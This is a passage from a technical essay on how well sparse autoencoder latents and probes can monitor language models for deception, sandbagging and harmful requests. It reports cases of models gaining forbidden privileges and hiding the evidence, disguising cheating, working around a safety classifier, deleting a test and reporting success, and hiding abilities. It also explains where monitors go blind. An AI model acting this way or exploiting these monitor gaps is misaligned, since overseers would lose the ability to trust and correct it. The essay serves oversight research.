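Given these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of concepts account for about 59 percent of all occurrences, which largely explains how an SAE can miss nine tenths of the concepts and still score 71 percent. Latents can also rebuild part of the rest, because their directions partly overlap with those of the missing concepts. But rarity isn't the only reason SAEs miss concepts. In the same study's test with equally common concepts, mentioned earlier, TopK recovered nearly all of them, but Matryoshka recovered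 almost none, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU also failed.

The 7 to 9 percent comes from an artificial test and is not an estimate for language models. In the test's 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active concepts produce interference of about 0.45 along any one direction, almost half the strength of a typical concept. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives about 0.2 even with 100 active concepts. The greater interference made the test harder than the real task, but its concepts were independent, which made it easier by ruling out absorption and most hedging.

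Korznikov and colleagues also found that the usual benchmarks poorly distinguish a good dictionary from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs came close to ordinary ones on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), how well automatic labels predicted activity (0.87 against 0.90), and the accuracy of single latents as classifiers for labelled concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

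The restriction is looser than it sounds, since a direction can satisfy it and still have 36 percent of its squared length in components learned in training. However, the researchers also tested completely fixed decoder directions. This lowered explained variance to 0.58, but in one comparison single latents had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in an ordinary SAE. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains any particular concept.

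### Different runs, different latents

Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared between two runs if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other run.

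Only 30 percent of latents were shared between training runs of SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The figure was 42 percent for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had precise descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with width, so the wide dictionaries that an operator might choose to cover rare concepts also vary more from run to run.

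Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents' directions lay in much the same subspace in every run. This suggests that the SAEs often represent the same content in different ways rather than simply losing it, as with the dense subspace described earlier.

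This is only partly reassuring for monitoring. The shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the full space, so knowing it does little to locate any one concept. A latent for a rare concept would also have little effect on average predictions, even if the concept were dangerous.

A developer who stops training an SAE when its reconstruction stops improving may stop too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs for a small model trained on modular arithmetic. Their reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the training data, but the agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues, who improved agreement by training SAEs on text the model had generated. If that text came from the model's conversations, it could also supply some of the concepts that web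 pages lack.

Another option is to combine latents from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But this selection could discard a deception latent that appeared in only one run, so an operator might do better to keep the whole pool. If a latent appears in 5 percent of runs, ten runs have a 40 percent chance of including it. If it appears in 30 percent, five runs have an 83 percent chance. More runs can't help with a concept that is absent from the training text.

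### What the error consists of

The reconstruction error is the activation minus the SAE's rebuilt version of it:

$$e = a - \hat{a}$$

Unexplained variance measures its size over many tokens. With $\bar{a}$ as the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ as an average over tokens, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is one minus this fraction.

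In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error in three models. They used two public SAE collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations to predict each activation's SAE error from the activation itself, and tested the predictions on the rest.

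The regressions explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, depending on the SAE. Predicting the whole error vector was harder. The share of variance explained ranged from 15 to 72 percent and was lower in wider SAEs and in those with a higher L0.

An SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation $a$, so a sufficiently complicated function could always predict the error exactly. Surprisingly, a linear function also predicts it well. A missing latent would produce linearly predictable error. If the dictionary has nothing for a concept with unit direction $v$, perpendicular to everything it can rebuild, then the error contains $(v \cdot a)\,v$, which is a linear function of $a$. A latent with an activation threshold produces error that no linear function can match exactly, because the concept's whole signal goes into the error until the concept is strong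 enough to activate the latent, and then the error along that direction disappears.

Some SAEs also produce reconstructions that are slightly smaller than the original activations, an error that would be easy to predict but uninteresting. Engels and colleagues found that the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but the predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so shrinkage explained only part of the predicted error.

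They then tested whether larger SAEs fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted the larger SAE's errors well, although less so when the two widths were far apart. An operator who moves to a larger dictionary can therefore expect the errors to shrink but stay concentrated mostly on the same tokens. If the original dictionary had large errors on tokens where a model lies, the larger one probably would too.

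Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts by looking at how it changed with width:

| Part of the error | How they estimated it | Expected change with width |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The linear error that larger SAEs would remove | Shrinks |
| Remaining linear error | The linear error left when they extrapolated to very large widths | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | What neither the SAE nor the linear prediction explains | Roughly constant in middle layers |

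The first part of the error is what missing latents would produce, and adding latents could fix it. The exact shares of the first two parts are uncertain because estimating them requires extrapolating a curve beyond the widths tested. In layers further from the middle, the nonlinear part also shrank a little as width increased.

The researchers trained new SAEs on each kind of error to test whether the nonlinear part was different. The SAE for linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for nonlinear error, and its automatic labels were about five percentage points more accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the nonlinear part may well contain some missing concepts too. Using a more powerful method to choose latent values with the same dictionary lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the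 nonlinear part almost unchanged.

### Whether the error affects the model

A monitor may not be able to safely ignore reconstruction error, because evidence suggests that it affects the model's output more than random noise would. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small by replacing activations with their reconstructions and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, it also replaced the activations with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did.

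The ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced a single activation, so errors adding up across many tokens do not fully explain it. Many reconstructions did no more harm than a random change, but others did far more. This variation was not related to how common the token was.

Readers of the post objected that a random direction is a poor comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random change falls mostly along directions the model hardly uses. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tried a more realistic comparison by moving each activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same average and covariance. If concepts are directions, such a difference is a mixture of concepts, some added and some removed.

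The gap then largely disappeared. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the new comparison changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount, though the match was worse at some other layers. So SAE errors in GPT-2 small do not seem to be unusually harmful for their size. A monitor still can't safely ignore them, because they disturb the model about as much as changing a real mixture of concepts would. Neither experiment shows which concepts the error contains.

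*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from refusal. After the researchers set latents to make a model refuse harmful requests, its compliance could return, mainly through the reconstruction error. The error can therefore carry enough information to change a safety-relevant behaviour. However, the study tested intervention rather than detection, so a monitor might still have recognised the same requests from the latents.

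### One concept in a good reconstruction

Explained variance is an average over all directions and all tokens, so it says almost nothing about a single rare concept. Suppose activations have an average squared distance of 400 from their mean, and an SAE explains 90 percent of this variance. The average squared error is then 40. Suppose also that a deception concept occurs on one token in 1,000, always with a strength of 2. It contributes about

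$$0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$$

to the variance. If the SAE went from rebuilding this concept perfectly to missing it completely, explained variance would fall from 90 percent to 89.999 percent. The error is large enough to contain 10,000 independent concepts of this size.

A linear probe for deception makes the loss on a single token visible. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, and leave out its constant for simplicity. Because the activation is the reconstruction plus the error, so is the score:

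$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \hat{a} + w \cdot e$$

The table shows four tokens and an alarm threshold of 1.0. The last column gives the result if a monitor applies the probe to the reconstruction alone.

| Token | Score on the reconstruction | Score on the error | Full score | Result without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Caught |
| Deceptive | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Missed |
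| Honest | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Correctly ignored |
| Honest | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.3 | False alarm |

Both deceptive tokens have a full score of 2.0, twice the threshold, but most of the second one's score comes from the error. Leaving out the error can also cause false alarms, as on the last token, where the error would have cancelled a misleading score.

A small error can cause a miss. If $w$ has length one, an error of length 1.7 can contribute 1.7 to the score. If the activation's squared distance from the mean is 400, the squared error of 2.89 is only 0.7 percent of it. An SAE could therefore explain 99.3 percent of that squared distance and still turn a clear alarm into a miss.

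This requires the error to point along the probe's direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance. In a space of 1,152 dimensions, an error with a squared length of 40 and a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.19. A concept missing from the dictionary is worse because it adds the same component to the error whenever it occurs, so the monitor loses the same part of the score every time. As with absorption, averaging over a longer response would not remove this loss.

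A latent classifier can sometimes outperform the probe applied to the reconstruction, because it can give weight to any latent that tends to be active during lies, even one whose direction has little overlap with $w$. How much accuracy this recovers on real tasks is a separate question. An operator with labelled lies can also calculate the split directly and use it to test for blind spots.

### Monitoring the error itself

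An operator could use the complete SAE to compute the error, record it, and train a linear probe on it. On the second deceptive token in the table, a probe with weights $w$ would give a score of 1.7 and raise an alarm. But if the operator has labelled examples of the concept, a probe on the complete activation is simpler, because it receives everything in both the reconstruction and the error and doesn't need the SAE.

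Probing the reconstruction error makes more sense alongside a latent classifier. The classifier would use latents that a person can inspect, and the probe would add whatever information the latents lack. If the probe contributed most of the score that triggered an alarm, the operator would know that the descriptions of the active latents did not explain it. The probe still needs labelled examples, so it offers no special protection against unanticipated kinds of deception.

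Training a second SAE on the error requires no labels, and Engels and colleagues found interpretable latents this way. But training would still favour the more common concepts among those the first SAE missed. For a concept that arises mainly in agent work, the second SAE would help only if its training text included such work.

The other remedy is to raise an alarm whenever the error is unusually large. This needs neither labels nor a latent for the concept, and in principle it could catch a strategy that nobody has thought of. But errors also differ in size for ordinary reasons, and a linear regression can predict 70 to 95 percent of that variation. An alarm based on size alone would therefore mostly flag tokens that the SAE always reconstructs badly. The operator could instead raise an alarm only when the error is larger than the regression predicts.

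The table estimates how much this would help, assuming that the squared error on harmless tokens is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. It also assumes that the missing concept lies entirely in the error and adds the square of its strength to the squared error, so a strength of 2 adds 4 and a strength of 5 adds 25. The threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of harmless tokens.

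| Variation in error size that the operator can predict | Recall for a concept of strength 2 | Recall for a concept of strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 57% |
| 70% | 6% | 99% |
| 95% | 30% | Almost 100% |

Under these assumptions, the corrected alarm works well for a strong concept but poorly for a weak one. A false-positive rate of 1 percent per token is also far too high for long responses. If tokens were independent, the alarm would flag 87 percent of harmless 200-token responses. A stricter threshold would lower recall, especially for the weak concept.

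The correction can also remove the signal it is meant to reveal. If the text used to fit the regression contains enough examples of the missing concept, the regression may predict the larger error that occurs when the concept is present, and the correction would then subtract it. To avoid this, the operator would need text without the concept, which is hard to guarantee when nobody has identified the concept.

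A large error means only that the SAE reconstructed the activation badly, which a rare language or an unusual file format might cause as easily as a lie. No published study seems to have tested reconstruction-error alarms on deception, so their recall and false-positive rate for detecting real lies are unknown. They would also miss concepts hidden by absorption. In the earlier derivation, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly while the parent latent is inactive, so the error is zero.

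## Latents labelled "deception" and actual lying

Most experiments on the faults of SAEs use concepts with clear labels, such as a word's first letter. Researchers have also examined latents while models lied or cheated, and their results seem to conflict. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that latents labelled as deception were mostly silent while models lied in a game. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes latents for manipulation and concealment that were active while the model broke rules and hid what it had done. The two groups used different methods to choose latents and to find examples of dishonesty.

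### How latents get their labels

To label a latent automatically, researchers usually give a language model the excerpts on which the latent activated most strongly, with the active tokens marked, and ask it to describe what they have in common. Some researchers then check the label by giving it to a model along with new excerpts and asking it to predict where the latent will be active.

The labelling model receives only text, which rarely shows whether its author is lying. "I haven't opened the letter" is a lie if the speaker has opened it and true otherwise, but the words are the same. The table compares a latent for deception as a topic with a latent for the act of lying, assuming both work perfectly.

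| Text | Topic latent | Act latent |
|---|---|---|
| A novel: "He had lied to her for years" | Active | Silent |
| Someone who has opened the letter: "I haven't opened it" | Silent | Active |
| Someone who hasn't opened the letter: "I haven't opened it" | Silent | Silent |
| A swindler: "I would never deceive you" | Active | Active |

The topic latent would probably get the label "deception", because its examples would be full of words like "lied" and "betrayal". The act latent's examples might be denials, excuses and sales pitches, which a labelling model could easily describe as "reassurance". An operator who searched the labels for "deception" would find the topic latent and miss the act latent. Checking the label wouldn't reveal the mistake, since "deception" does predict where the topic latent is active in ordinary text.

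A dictionary may also have latents for the topic of deception but none for the act of deceiving, because the text used to train most SAEs contains few or none of the model's own lies.

### Lies in a party game

DeLeeuw and colleagues needed clear examples of lying, so they adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. They gave each model a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth. The model plays the Fascist Leader, and its side wins if the other players elect it president. Two of them demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces this, and the new president can pardon a lie. The model then writes its speech, and it has lied if it claims to be a Liberal.

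All 38 models lied at least once, but the researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials on each, so this is weak evidence about any single model. A model that lies 22 percent of the time would lie in both of two trials about one time in 20. The prompt also told models to play ruthlessly to win, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would lie on their own initiative. That matters less for testing a monitor, which only requires clear lies.

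To read the latents, the researchers used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. They searched its automatic labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", much as an operator might when building a monitor. DeLeeuw and colleagues name five of the latents they examined:

| Latent | Automatic label | Activity during lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |
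| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly silent |

Latent 10248's inactivity was probably correct, because the game has nothing to do with news. Latent 1741's inactivity is harder to explain, since the lies were in political speeches. Latent 5665 may have responded to the topic of secrecy, as the rules repeatedly mention secret roles and hidden loyalties. Readings from honest speeches in the same game would help show whether it did, but the researchers don't report any.

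The rules also mention deception and lying several times, so a latent that reliably tracks deception as a topic should have been active there. The researchers don't say whether their readings covered the whole prompt or only the model's speech. The inactive latents could still be topic latents if the readings covered only the speech, but if the rules were included, the labels seem to be wrong even about the topic.

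The paper's description of the latents as "mostly silent" also conflicts with an appendix that describes latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", although the appendix may mean only that the keyword search kept returning them. The paper doesn't quantify "mostly silent". Nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many lies were examined and how many activated each latent, or a false-positive rate without honest speeches.

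The researchers also tested the same latents on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4, acting as a stockbroker, lied to its managers about using inside information. The deception latents were mostly inactive there too. But GPT-4 told those lies, and the SAE captured only how Gemma represented them while reading the transcripts, so the result is weak evidence about how Gemma's latents behave when Gemma itself lies.

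### Attempts to switch off lying

If a latent helps cause lies, suppressing it should make a model more honest. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, with an SAE from Goodfire. To avoid politics, they used a version of the game about snails and slugs, in which the model leads the slugs and lies by claiming to be a snail. They adjusted more than 100 latents by hand, on a scale from −1 (complete suppression) to +1 (maximum activity).

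Suppressing latents labelled as deception did not stop the model from lying. It also lied when a latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to either end of its scale. The method did work for simpler concepts. For example, suppressing a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie, but made the model's answers badly incoherent. Maximising a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Maximising one labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not, so this latent seems to have some connection with lying, though its label describes the victims.

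These results are weak evidence about monitoring. A latent could be active during every lie without causing any of them. Suppressing one latent may also do little if several latents represent the concept, or if the reconstruction error can restore the behaviour, as Cui and colleagues found for refusal.

In one transcript from Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Weakening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. An unexpected result from steering therefore doesn't show that a latent is irrelevant.

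### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that gave Llama 70B a chance to trade on inside information and sorted its responses into three groups: those in which the model made the trade, those in which it found a trade but did not make it, and all others, which they counted as refusals. The third group was the largest.

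They then calculated each latent's average value in the first and third groups and ranked the latents by the absolute difference. They did this with two Goodfire SAEs, one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one for the 70-billion-parameter model. Trades and refusals formed separate clusters in two-dimensional plots of the latent values for both SAEs.

However, making an illegal trade is not the same as lying about it. The top latents from the smaller model had these labels:

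- Quantity fields in structured data
- Securities market regulation
- Financial trading transactions
- Trade execution code patterns

A response that makes a trade contains an order with a quantity, and a refusal usually doesn't. These latents could therefore separate the two groups without any information about ethics or deception, just as a text search for trade orders could. To test for deception, the researchers would have needed to compare honest and dishonest reports of the same trade.

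The plots also don't measure how well the latents would work on new cases. With about 65,000 latents and only 149 prompts, some latents will differ between the groups by chance. A fair test would choose latents using some prompts and measure recall and false positives on the rest.

### Why the latents might have been silent

At least five explanations are consistent with the deception latents not activating in the game. The table lists them with an observation that would support each one.

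| Explanation | What happens during the lie | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The latent tracks the topic of deception, or something else entirely | It is active on honest text about deception and silent on many kinds of lies |
| Absorption | A more specific latent, such as one for bluffing in games, takes over the content | The activation still contains the silent latent's decoder direction |
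| Splitting | Several narrower latents are active, and the keyword search missed them | Other latents are active on lies but not on matching honest speeches |
| Missing latent | The concept stays in the reconstruction error | A linear probe detects the lie in the activation but not in the reconstruction |
| Role-play | The model represents its speech as a move in a game, not as deception | The latents are active on lies outside games |

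The first four are faults in the monitor or its SAE. The fifth would be a fact about the model, and a linear probe for deception might miss the lie as well. The fifth is a serious possibility here because bluffing is normal in the game and the prompt required the model to try to win. However, at least one model did describe the move as a lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning during the game that it could lie because the system had no way to check, but the researchers had no SAE for that model.

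The explanations can also apply together. For instance, a latent labelled "deception and manipulation" might track stories about swindlers, while no latent captures the model's representation of its own bluff.

### Monitoring Claude during training

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it had used the latents of an SAE to search training transcripts for misconduct. It had trained the SAE on a version of Claude Mythos Preview from post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to act as an assistant. The SAE took its input from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

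An automated system wrote pairs of contrasting examples for concepts including deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and the researchers used these pairs to find matching latents rather than relying on label searches. They added other latents that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts. The pairs can help find a useful latent with a misleading label, but only if the examples differ in whether someone actually deceives, not just in how much they mention deception.

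The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest value that each latent reached in each one. They flagged a transcript if any latent's highest value was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Because the method measures how strongly a latent activates, it can work even for a latent that is active in most transcripts. But monitoring more latents flags more ordinary transcripts, and 30 independent latents would together flag about 26 percent of them.

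Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character expressed it. People reviewed the most worrying clusters that remained. So some of the flags came from text *about* a concept, as we would expect from the table of topic and act latents. Removing those clusters gets rid of these false alarms, but it could also discard a real deception that the model presented as fiction.

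The table shows three episodes that this process found, followed by two cover-ups from Anthropic's internal coding sessions.

| What the model did | Concepts of the active latents |
|---|---|
| Searched for files that described how its task would be scored | Strategic manipulation |
| Opened an application finder to run commands outside the tools provided | Stealthy investigation, security bypass |
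| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over wrongdoing |
| Gave itself forbidden privileges through a configuration file, then removed the evidence | Backdoors, malware, strategic manipulation, concealed or deceptive actions |
| Submitted an answer it was not supposed to see and disguised how it knew | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation |

The last episode is the best evidence that latents can track an act and not just a topic. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. No worrying latents were active while it wrote the search, so that part of the transcript serves as a rough control. Latents for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. Latents for manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active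 when the model widened its confidence interval to look less certain than it was.

A monitor reading the text could also have caught this episode, because the model wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In the other cover-up, it called its own method "sneaky". Latents are more valuable when the text contains no such clue. In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model then left a place for the setting and a comment telling the user to add it. Latents for secrecy and evasion were active while it wrote the comment, which mentioned neither.

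Even then, output from an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Latents for secrecy may therefore be active when a model gets around a restriction without intending to deceive anyone. Similarly, in the case of the emptied files, the deletion tool was missing because of a bug and the model's solution was valid, so an operator looking for misconduct might count the guilt latent's activity as a false alarm.

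### Why flagged episodes cannot show recall

If researchers find episodes because a latent was active, the latent was active in all of them. Such episodes can show that a monitor is useful, but they can't show how many others it missed.

Suppose a monitor screens 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, of which 20 turn out to be deceptive. The recall depends entirely on the number of deceptive transcripts among the other 99,000:

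| Deceptive transcripts in total | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 80% |
| 200 | 180 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 1% |

The reviewers would see the same 1,000 transcripts in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If there were 180 misses, they would need to read about 1,650 unflagged transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would also have to recognise the deception when they saw it, which is hardest when the text contains no sign of it.

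The two studies seem to conflict largely because they searched in opposite directions. DeLeeuw and colleagues started with lies and checked whether chosen latents were active, which measures recall, although they didn't report the counts. Anthropic's flagging process started with active latents and looked for misconduct. A latent could be inactive during 90 percent of lies and still be active in several striking episodes if the collection of transcripts were large enough. The studies also used different models, SAEs and methods of choosing latents, so Anthropic's latents may in fact have been better.

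Anthropic does not say that latents led it to the two cover-ups from coding sessions, but the researchers looked for relevant latents after they knew what the model had done. With a large dictionary, they might well find an active latent with a fitting description in any transcript. A stricter test would choose the latents first, then count how many known cover-ups activated them.

Anthropic reports one case in which an SAE apparently missed a concept. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion. On about 10 percent of tokens, the activation verbalizer described the model as thinking about how a grader would judge its work, but the researchers found no latents for this.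 They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one.

That would be a missing latent, and Anthropic noticed it only by using a second method on the same transcript. The verbalizer can invent details, so it isn't a perfect check, but Anthropic trusted it in this case because grading came up in its output for so many tokens.

By June 2026, Anthropic had switched from SAE latents to probes for flagging transcripts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes probes trained for dishonesty, reward hacking and other concepts. The probes ran on every transcript during most of post-training. An AI investigator then examined worrying transcripts, mainly with a newer verbalizer. In one of them, the model described an image in detail although it had received only a placeholder. The verbalizer's output repeatedly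 described the answer as fabricated, while the answer itself showed no sign of doubt.

Anthropic gives no reason for replacing latents with probes, so the change isn't evidence that the latents had failed. The switch increases coverage but doesn't remove the selection problem. One case of reward hacking was discovered because a probe for "feeling bored" happened to flag it. That was useful, but it leaves open what the probes for reward hacking had missed.

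### Models trained to hide their abilities

To measure a monitor's recall, researchers need cases they know about without relying on the monitor. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) created such cases in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they hid their abilities during an evaluation, for example by answering questions wrongly on purpose. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

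The auditing team didn't use SAEs, because training one for every model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew which models sandbagged, the researchers tested whether an SAE would have helped. They used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which has 65,536 latents and was trained on chat conversations. Both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on a set of hacking challenges. A password restored their performance, so the researchers could compare each model with and without sandbagging.

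They started with 100 harmless instructions and counted how often each latent was among the ten most active. The table lists some of the latents that stood out. A dash means that the latent was not among the ten most frequent for that model.

| Automatic label, shortened | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a programming error | – | 100 | 9 |
| Careful language with hedging | – | 68 | 99 |
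| Should reject the user's request | – | – | 60 |
| Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles | – | 81 | 35 |

The first three might have made an auditor suspicious. For the original model, the most frequent latents were for ordinary things such as step-by-step reasoning. But these readings come from harmless instructions, not from the evaluations on which the models underperformed, so they may reflect changes from the extra training that are unrelated to sandbagging. The Indonesian and Malay latent also casts doubt on the labels, since the instructions were in English. Either its label is wrong, or the extra training changed the activations so much that the latent no longer means what it did in the original model.

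A more specific latent, 17006, had the label "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, it rose more on evaluations than on harmless chat, and the increase was larger than in the original model or in Cedar with the password. This difference appeared only after the researchers corrected for the latent's lower values in Cedar on harmless chat. The latent was not among the most active ones, so an auditor who looked only at those would have missed it. Its value corresponded only weakly to the amount of sandbagging. In Oak, its value did not differ significantly with and without the password.

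Latent labels could also cause false alarms. On the evaluations, the original model's most active latent was labelled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although the model never explicitly refused. An auditor could easily have concluded from this that an innocent model was sandbagging. The researchers couldn't measure how often such mistakes would happen, because they had no SAEs for the game's three innocent models.

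Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on how useful SAEs would have been. The suspicious latents seemed more prominent in the sandbagging models, but the researchers already knew the answers when they searched, and some of their comparisons used model versions that the auditors did not have. They also found no single latent that reliably identified both models.

Taylor and colleagues add that the models may not have represented their poor performance as deliberate. Training a model to imitate a weaker one may create a habit that involves no concept of deception, in which case no latent for deception could be active. The auditors found some evidence against this explanation for Cedar. Linear probes they had trained on honest and dishonest statements gave it higher scores across many evaluations, and higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The probes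 showed no such difference for Oak.

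## How much accuracy is lost by reading latents instead of activations

A monitor that watches a few chosen latents can fail because someone chose the wrong ones. To separate that problem from losses caused by the SAE itself, researchers train one classifier on activations and another on latents, using the same labelled examples, and test both on the same new cases. The gap between their scores is a rough measure of how much useful information the SAE loses.

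### What the gap can measure

Most latent classifiers use only a small share of the latents, so a poor selection can widen the accuracy gap even if the dictionary has lost no information. Researchers can check for this by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which draws on every latent. A latent classifier can also beat a linear probe on the activations. The latents contain no extra information, but the encoder's thresholds let the classifier separate cases that no linear function of the activation can. A gap of zero may therefore be the result of losses on some cases offset by gains on others.

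A small gap can also mean that both classifiers fail. *Before the Last Token* (2026) describes probes that caught most plainly worded harmful requests but missed many inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The probes used only the activation at the last token, but scores were often high at earlier tokens, near the harmful request. A latent classifier limited to the last token might well miss the same prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 15 models. On reworded requests and jailbreaks, linear probes detected harm only about as well as classifiers trained on the text alone.

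The gap also doesn't measure accuracy on kinds of cases missing from the test data. If the training and test examples include no false financial statements, the gap could be zero even if the latent classifier would miss every such statement and the probe would catch them.

### Harmful requests

The penalty on dense latents came from a larger project at Google DeepMind, whose results Smith and colleagues published in March 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether latents could detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

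The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks added, and these still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. Other examples placed harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting the text's words. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were absent from the classifiers' training data.

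A linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. Sets of five or more latents closed most of the gap on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the researchers trained them further on chat conversations. This closed only about half the gap. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference. More relevant training text therefore wasn't enough to give the SAE a good latent for harmful intent.

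The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how much lower these probes' AUROC was than that of probes trained on the activations.

| SAE | Training examples | Familiar test examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts, but for both SAEs it was more than 15 times as large on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction error probably contained some of the information the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts. Feature absorption alone would not explain the larger loss, because it leaves the reconstruction intact.

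Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. Smith and colleagues suspect that both this and faults in the SAE contributed to the loss of accuracy.

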